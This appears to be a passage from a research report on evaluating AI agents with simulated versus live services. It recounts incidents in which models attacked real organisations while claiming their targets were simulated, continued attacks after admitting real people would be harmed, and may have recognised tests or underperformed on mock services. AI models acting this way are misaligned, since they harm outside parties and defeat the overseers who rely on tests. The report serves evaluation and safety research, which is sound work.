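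The improved scenarios were still far from convincing. When a copy of Sonnet 4.6 had to choose the more realistic of two transcripts, it chose the simulated one over a real conversation 26% of the time, up from 10%. For Opus 4.8, the figure rose from 2% to 7%. A model that couldn't tell them apart would choose the simulated one about 50% of the time.

### Live services that agents took for simulated ones

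Agents can also mistake real systems for simulated ones. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations in six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed. Each of the six was a hacking exercise with a fictional target, and the prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. The environment was connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built it. The models did not break out of an isolated environment, and Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries a correction on this point.

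The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one. In all four of its runs, it recognised that the company's systems were real and carried on. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. Early on, it had reasoned that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, but it then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the date was 2026. An internal research model broke into one company's application, concluded that the target had nothing to do with the exercise, and stopped.

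Anthropic first said that the models had believed what the prompt told them, "arguably reasonably", and that the set-up was more at fault than the models. In September, after further experiments, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. It had shown separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of the original run's actions, one at a time and without the history. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems, whereas Mythos 5 had clearly labelled about 1% that way during the run.

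Anthropic also restarted the run just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, and added signs that the internet was real. The share of runs in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted against the target stayed at about 45%. A blunt statement that the service was on the public internet and was not a copy stopped the model from using its original route, although in 22% of runs it then looked for a simulated way to upload the package. This comparison is much better controlled than the one between ordinary and realistic scenarios, because the task stayed the same. However, it covers only a few steps of one run by one model, and another model simulated some of the replies.

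Some of Mythos 5's mistakes involved the services that this kind of test tends to simulate. While looking for a way to pay for a phone number, it speculated that a cryptocurrency payment firm might have a button for simulating a payment, because simulations often do. It took bot protection on a registration page as a sign of the real internet, then reversed that conclusion in the next step. Its expectations about what mocks usually include and leave out were fairly accurate, and a mock sign-up page with no bot protection would have matched them.

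### The investigation of Mythos 5's reasoning

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines AISI's July run, in which Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a stranger's open-source project. The researchers went back to the point just before the agent submitted the code. Long runs exceed the amount of text a model can process at once, so the agent periodically summarises its progress and continues from the summary. The researchers added up to 16 clarifications to this summary, saying that the project's maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then let the agent continue for up to 50 turns, with another model simulating the internet. Separately, they asked the agent what it thought of the situation.

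After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. It continued the attack anyway in every run, even with all 16 clarifications, though the group counted preparing an attack as continuing it. When the group added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs.

Mythos 5 often justified its behavior by saying that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 of its arguments for this that they considered plainly invalid. The most common, in about 90% of its answers, was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though plenty of human programmers keep such a file. Occasionally it argued that the websites it visited agreed with one another, as they would in a very good simulation, and no amount of realism would have persuaded it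 out of that reasoning.

All the invalid arguments supported continuing. Mythos 5 also became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as the attack went on, although in 18 of 25 runs another model judged that the new evidence made this less likely. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, and suspect that training had favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish the task. They had no access to the details of that training, so this explanation is a guess.

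Mythos 5 was the worst case, but six of the seven models in the main comparison frequently attacked in conditions where they said, when asked, that this would harm real people. Opus 5.5 never attacked. The size of the gap between what the models said and what they did depends on the question asked. When the group asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models.

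A further experiment put eight models into 100 invented hacking exercises where earlier attempts had failed and an attack on an outside party offered a way forward:

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Runs in which it stated that its tools' results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | under 10% |
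| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | under 10% |

Recognising the simulation can't fully explain the attacks, since the model that attacked most often rarely said its results were fabricated, but it could explain a good part of GPT-6 Astra's figure. The low figures for Anthropic's newer models are hard to interpret because those models often suspected that someone was testing their conduct, whereas Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. The newer models may be better behaved or better at recognising the test.

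The simulated services affected these results too. An agent usually had to open an account before it could attack, and Souly and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra's runs often ended with it stuck at a simulated CAPTCHA or unable to get an email address. Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly gave similar practical obstacles as their reasons for not carrying out an attack. The same models would probably have misbehaved more if signing up had been easier, so measured willingness also depends on how strict the simulated service is.

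### What this means for simulated banks and clouds

If an agent refuses to open an account at a mock bank, testers should treat the refusal as closer to a missing result than to evidence that the agent can't do the task. They can report refusals separately and look for agents that do less than they could without saying so, though this is harder. They can also test a "helpful-only" version of the model, without the usual safety training, as Anthropic says it sometimes does. This version should refuse less often on ethical grounds, but it might still make less effort because the bank is fake.

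It is just as hard to tell from a simulation whether an agent would be willing to cause harm in a real service. In the experiments on Mythos 5, stronger evidence that the environment was real changed what the model said much more than what it did. This suggests that an agent that remarks that a mock bank looks fake and then empties a customer's account might do the same with real money. Newer models may be different. In Anthropic's simulated version of the package incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, against about 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated. If they believed this, the simulation would overstate the harm they would do to real customers, but if it was an excuse, they could also use it at a real bank. None of these experiments put real money at risk, so the question is open.

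Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI advise testers to err on the side of concern and treat misconduct as important evidence of misalignment, meaning a failure to act as people intend, even when the agent's reasoning mentions a simulation. They point out that models also make such remarks in real use. OpenAI found them in 0.76% of its internal traffic.

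## Checking simulations against live services

Testers can find out most directly how a cloud provider would treat an agent by having one apply for an account. They disagree about when this is worth the risk, and AISI became much more cautious about it in 2026.

### The dispute over live testing

Live tests are useful because they are the only way to observe some of a provider's decisions, such as risk scores, account reviews and suspensions. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that a success proves a system can do at least that task, but that testers can make statistical predictions only about tasks drawn from the same set as the ones they tested. Tasks on a mock of AWS are not drawn from the same set as tasks on the real AWS, so results on the mock can't support statistical predictions about the real service.

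AISI gave its agents open internet access in July 2026 for a similar reason. It wanted to match the conditions of a capable human attacker, and the agents also needed to download tools. The incident that followed is an argument for live testing, because it produced a record of how GitHub treats an agent that opens accounts. Anyone writing a mock beforehand would have had to guess at most of that.

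It is also the best argument against live testing. The agents' targets had not agreed to take part in an experiment, and AISI and GitHub had to remove what the agents left behind and notify the people the agents had contacted. The agents had also broken GitHub's terms of service, and a similar test at a bank might break the law. Under the UK's Fraud Act 2006, a dishonest false statement made to gain money or property can be an offence even if nobody loses anything. Researchers could argue that they were not being dishonest, but few laboratories would want to have to make that argument in court.

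Live tests are also hard to repeat, partly because the tests themselves change the service. If a provider refuses an agent nine times, its fraud systems can draw on those attempts when they assess the tenth. A second laboratory repeating the experiment would therefore be testing a service that the first had already changed.

Simon Willison, a software developer, wrote in August 2026 that he was most surprised by the complete lack of network sandboxing in AISI's runs. His criticism is fair, but it applies more to open internet access than to live testing in general. In some runs, a faulty prompt had also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task by permitted means, though agents misbehaved in some correctly configured runs too. A test would be much safer if it let an agent reach only one sign-up page, at a provider that has agreed to take part. The provider's agreement would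 also remove most of the legal objections, so much of the dispute depends on whether providers will agree.

### What AISI changed

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. On 1 October 2026, it announced that it had finished the first phase of its security work, with support from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, and could resume most evaluations. It had made three changes.

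AISI's cyber tests used to give agents open internet access by default, although its other evaluations already had fine-grained network controls. Staff now have to justify giving an agent access. In July, AISI had only general security monitoring. The new monitoring covers each test as it runs and can flag or block an action. AISI also redesigned the tests themselves, assuming that a capable model may try to go beyond its task, and added checks that an agent can solve each task by the intended route.

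If an agent can't reach real services such as GitHub, testers have to simulate whatever the task requires, as AISI did in its tests of GPT-6 Astra, published on 28 September. Every refusal the agent meets then comes from the testers' own software, so a mistake in the simulation directly affects the score. The test includes no live service that would reveal the mistake.

### Methods between simulation and live testing

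Testers don't have to choose between a sealed simulation and the open internet. *Navigating the Edge-Cloud Continuum* (2025), a survey of research on distributed computing, reports that researchers often combine simulators, emulators and small trials on real systems. Five methods could do something similar for agent tests:

| Method | Errors | Rate limits | Interface drift | Risk scores | Review delays |
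|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the same tests on the emulator and the live service | Yes | Only if the tests exceed them | Yes, if repeated | No | No |
| Mix simulated and real requests | Yes, for the real requests | Yes, for the real requests | Yes, for the real requests | Only if the sign-up or payment is real | Only if the sign-up is real |
| Use a provider's test accounts with real risk scoring | Yes | If they match the live limits | Yes, if the provider keeps them up to date | Yes | If staff review them as usual |
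| Ask volunteers to open real accounts | Only those they happen to meet | Rarely | Yes, if repeated | Only as a refusal rate for honest people | Yes |
| Fit a mock to measurements | Only those the testers add | From published figures | No, until someone measures again | As a rate, without the reasons | Yes |

### Running the same tests on both

LocalStack uses the first method to check its AWS emulator. According to its *Parity Testing*, a test first runs against AWS and saves the responses as a "snapshot". The same test then runs against the emulator, and the program compares the new responses with the snapshot.

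Alchemy, which makes software for setting up cloud services, has automated the repairs as well. Its paper *Looping the Generation of Local Emulators* describes a test suite with a switch that sends every request either to AWS or to an emulator. When a test passes on AWS but fails on the emulator, AI agents correct the emulator and add a check for that fault. They are not allowed to loosen the original test. In one case, AWS began sending a program's output before the program had finished, but the emulator sent nothing until the end. A test failed because of this difference, and the agents corrected the emulator.

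By August 2026, the emulator passed 396 tests and imitated 219 kinds of resource across about 39 AWS services. Four services accounted for 206 of the tests, so the other services averaged about five each. Passing shows that the emulator matches AWS on the requests in the suite, but an agent may well send others.

Alchemy counts the emulator's lack of rate limits as an advantage because its tests finish sooner. Someone testing agents would have to add those limits to match the live service.

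Repeating the comparison shows when the live service has changed. LocalStack checks AWS's published specifications for changes every week, according to Mazhar and colleagues. Bhatnagar and colleagues want their generated emulator to keep correcting itself as the real cloud changes, but they ran their reported comparison without the correction step, so it doesn't show how well this would work.

None of these comparisons can capture risk scores or account reviews. The tester's own account has already passed those checks before the first request.

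### Mixing simulated and real requests

Because using the live service for every test costs money, Mazhar and colleagues built a tool called ET that uses it only when the emulator might be wrong. Its most economical version works like this:

1. ET runs a test on the emulator and records the requests.
2. If the test used no requests known to behave differently on the live service, ET accepts the result.
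3. Otherwise, ET looks for the same sequence of requests and replies in a list of sequences that have already given matching results on both. If it finds the sequence, it accepts the result.
4. If not, ET runs the test on the live service. If the results match, it adds the sequence to the list.

The group tried ET on five software projects. ET avoided all the live requests for one project, 99% for another and none for a third. The savings in money may be small, since running 189 tests 500 times on the live service cost $74.50 for one project, Orleans.

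ET would suit agents less well than ordinary software tests. It runs each test entirely on either the simulated service or the live one, because switching partway through would require keeping the stored data on both in sync. An agent's run is one long test, and the agent may send its requests in a different order each time. Variable request order already limits the list in step 3, which on its own avoided only 0.4% of live requests for Orleans.

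A simpler approach would split an agent's task into stages. The agent could sign up with a mock provider and, once approved, receive a real server that the testers had rented. The test would then include the live provider's errors and rate limits for running servers, without the agent applying to that provider. It would not cover the provider's risk scores or reviews.

The live part of a test would need tight restrictions. *Securing AI testing environments* recommends limited permissions, short-lived login credentials that operators can quickly revoke, and practice at shutting a test down. Set-up mistakes are also a risk. Irregular built the exercises in which Claude models reached real companies. Its chief executive said in November that the company had not configured its isolation controls for its tests, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*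 (2026). A similar mistake might be harder to notice in a partly live test, which needs some outside connection anyway.

### Test accounts with real risk scoring

A provider could let agents apply through a sandbox that uses its real fraud model. Of the sandboxes discussed earlier, Plaid's comes closest to this, because its risk check is fully functional.

A cloud provider could issue test identities and payment cards, so the tester would not need to invent a person. It would score each account application with the same model it uses for customers, and mark the application as a test to keep it from affecting the provider's fraud records. The tester would receive only the decision. If the provider's reviewers didn't know which applications were tests, the waiting times would be realistic too.

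This is the best way to measure how often a provider would refuse agents, but the test identities would be a weak point. A new identity has no purchase history, and the fraud model might reject it for that reason alone. The provider could invent a history or set the model to ignore the missing one, but either choice would affect the refusal rate.

Providers may also have little reason to help. Mazhar and colleagues did speak to providers with strong incentives to improve their emulators, because good emulators attract developers. Those providers raised no confidentiality concerns when describing how requests behave, but they would probably be much less open about fraud decisions. A provider might still agree to publish an overall refusal rate, since that would be enough to build a mock and wouldn't help fraudsters much.

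### Measurements by volunteers

Testers can learn something about a provider's decisions without using agents, by having volunteers apply for accounts in their own names and with their own payment cards. Each volunteer would record when they applied, whether the provider refused them immediately or asked for more information, and when it made a final decision. The testers should ask the provider first, because its terms may restrict this and a burst of sign-ups from one project could look like fraud.

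Researchers have already used recruited people to check simulated customers, which are language models that bring requests to the agent being tested. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated customers with 451 people who took the customer's place in 165 airline and shopping tasks. The simulated customers were too cooperative and rarely objected to the agent's mistakes, so the agent succeeded more often with them than with people. A simulated support desk or account reviewer could easily be too cooperative as well.

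The group also measured how far the agent's success rate depended on who played the customer. They sorted the tasks into five groups by difficulty and calculated

average gap = sum over the groups of (share of tasks in the group × difference between the two success rates)

The average gap was about 17 percentage points with GPT-5.1 as the customer and about 10 with the older GPT-4o. Separate groups of people also differed by about 8 points, so part of each gap is ordinary variation. Testers could use the same formula to compare a simulated service with a live one, and estimate the ordinary variation by measuring the live service twice.

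### A worked calibration

Volunteers' measurements can replace some of the guesses in a mock. In an invented example, 200 volunteers apply for accounts at a hosting company, which approves 150 immediately, refuses 30 at once and sends 20 to review. The median wait for a review is two days, and staff approve 12 of the 20.

| Setting in the mock | Value | 95% range, allowing for chance |
|---|---|---|
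| Immediate refusal | 15% (30 of 200) | 10% to 20% |
| Review | 10% (20 of 200) | 6% to 14% |
| Immediate approval | 75% (150 of 200) | 69% to 81% |
| Approval after review | 60% (12 of 20) | About 39% to 81% |
| Wait for a review | One of the 20 recorded waits, chosen at random (median two days) | Median between the sixth-shortest and the sixth-longest wait |

The range for immediate refusals comes from the usual formula for a proportion:

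margin = 1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.05

Halving the margin would take four times as many volunteers, or 800. The approval rate after review is much less certain because it depends on only 20 people.

When an agent submits a correct form, the mock picks a random number between 0 and 1. It refuses the application if the number is below 0.15, sends it to review if the number is between 0.15 and 0.25, and otherwise approves it. For a review, the mock picks one of the 20 recorded waits, moves its clock forward by that much, and then approves the application with 60% probability. The testers can save and reuse the random numbers so that every model faces the same decisions.

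For an agent that fills in the form correctly 90% of the time,

chance of getting an account = 0.9 × (0.75 + 0.10 × 0.60) ≈ 73%

If the true rate of immediate refusal were 10% instead of 15%, and the review figures stayed the same, the result would be 77%. At 20%, it would be 68%.

The 200 sign-ups don't show whether the mock should keep a record of applicants it has rejected. The company rejected 30 volunteers, and the researchers could get a rough answer by asking them to apply again.

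Engineers already use measured delays in other simulations. *LLM-Emu* (2026) describes an emulator for the software that runs language models, which replaces only the graphics processor's work with a delay drawn from earlier measurements. The emulator closely matched the real system's overall speed, but was less accurate about the wait for the first piece of text, which depends on queues and start-up. A mock's review times would have the same problem. If 50 agents applied on the same day, a real review desk might fall behind, but the mock would give each agent a wait from an ordinary day.

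### Why the rates may not apply to agents

The 15% in the example is the share of honest people the company turns away. It could refuse agents far more often. In the US government's tests, the best document system accepted about 97% of genuine documents and under 1% of fakes. A mock that applied the rate for genuine documents to every document would accept about 97% of fakes.

A live provider would probably refuse an agent more often than a volunteer, because the agent has no purchase history and its visit may look automated, so the volunteers' refusal rate is best treated as a minimum. A minimum suits the ruling-out view, but gives much less support to the claim that an agent that passes would get a real account.

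A person may fail an identity check because of poor lighting, and a platform built for agents may allow automated visits. Volunteers may also differ from a provider's usual customers, especially if they all live in one country.

Until a provider lets researchers measure its refusal rate for agents, testers can try several values. With immediate refusal rates of 15%, 50% and 90%, and no reviews, the agent in the example would get an account in about 77%, 45% and 9% of attempts. Testers can calculate those figures without running a test, but a test also shows what the agent does after a refusal.

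### What a test report should disclose

Readers can judge a score much better if they know what the simulated services left out. *A Consolidated Deployment Edition of a Microservice Core-Banking Platform* (2026), for example, compares two versions of a banking system on an emulator of AWS. It says that the emulator models AWS's interfaces but not their delays or rate limits, and that running everything on one machine removed the usual network delays. It explains that its finding is therefore the comparison between the two versions, and that the absolute speeds are not measurements of AWS. A report on agents could likewise say that its scores compare models with one another but don't predict how often any of them would succeed at a real provider.

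LocalStack's *Implementation details for API events* marks which requests appear in tests that have also run against AWS, and which have a snapshot comparison. An agent test usually needs far fewer requests than LocalStack covers, so test developers could label every request in the reference solution the same way.

For a simulated cloud sign-up, a short disclosure might look like this, again with invented details:

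| What to disclose | Example |
|---|---|
| Type and date | A mock of one provider's sign-up pages as they were in March 2026 |
| Comparison with the live service | The testers compared 40 requests in September and found two differences, which remain |
| Missing decisions | No bot defence and no account closures |
| Source of the refusal rate | 200 volunteers, of whom the provider immediately refused 15% (95% range 10% to 20%) |
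| Repeat applications | The mock forgets earlier attempts |
| Rate limits and time | No rate limits; the clock moves forward during reviews |
| The agent's behaviour | The agent refused to continue in 6 of 100 runs and called the service fake in 15 |
| Internet access | None |

Testers should also report whether each omission probably makes the test easier or harder. In this example, the missing bot defence and the mock's poor memory both make it easier, while the agent's six refusals could hide an ability it has. Testers can do all this without revealing how a real provider detects fraud.
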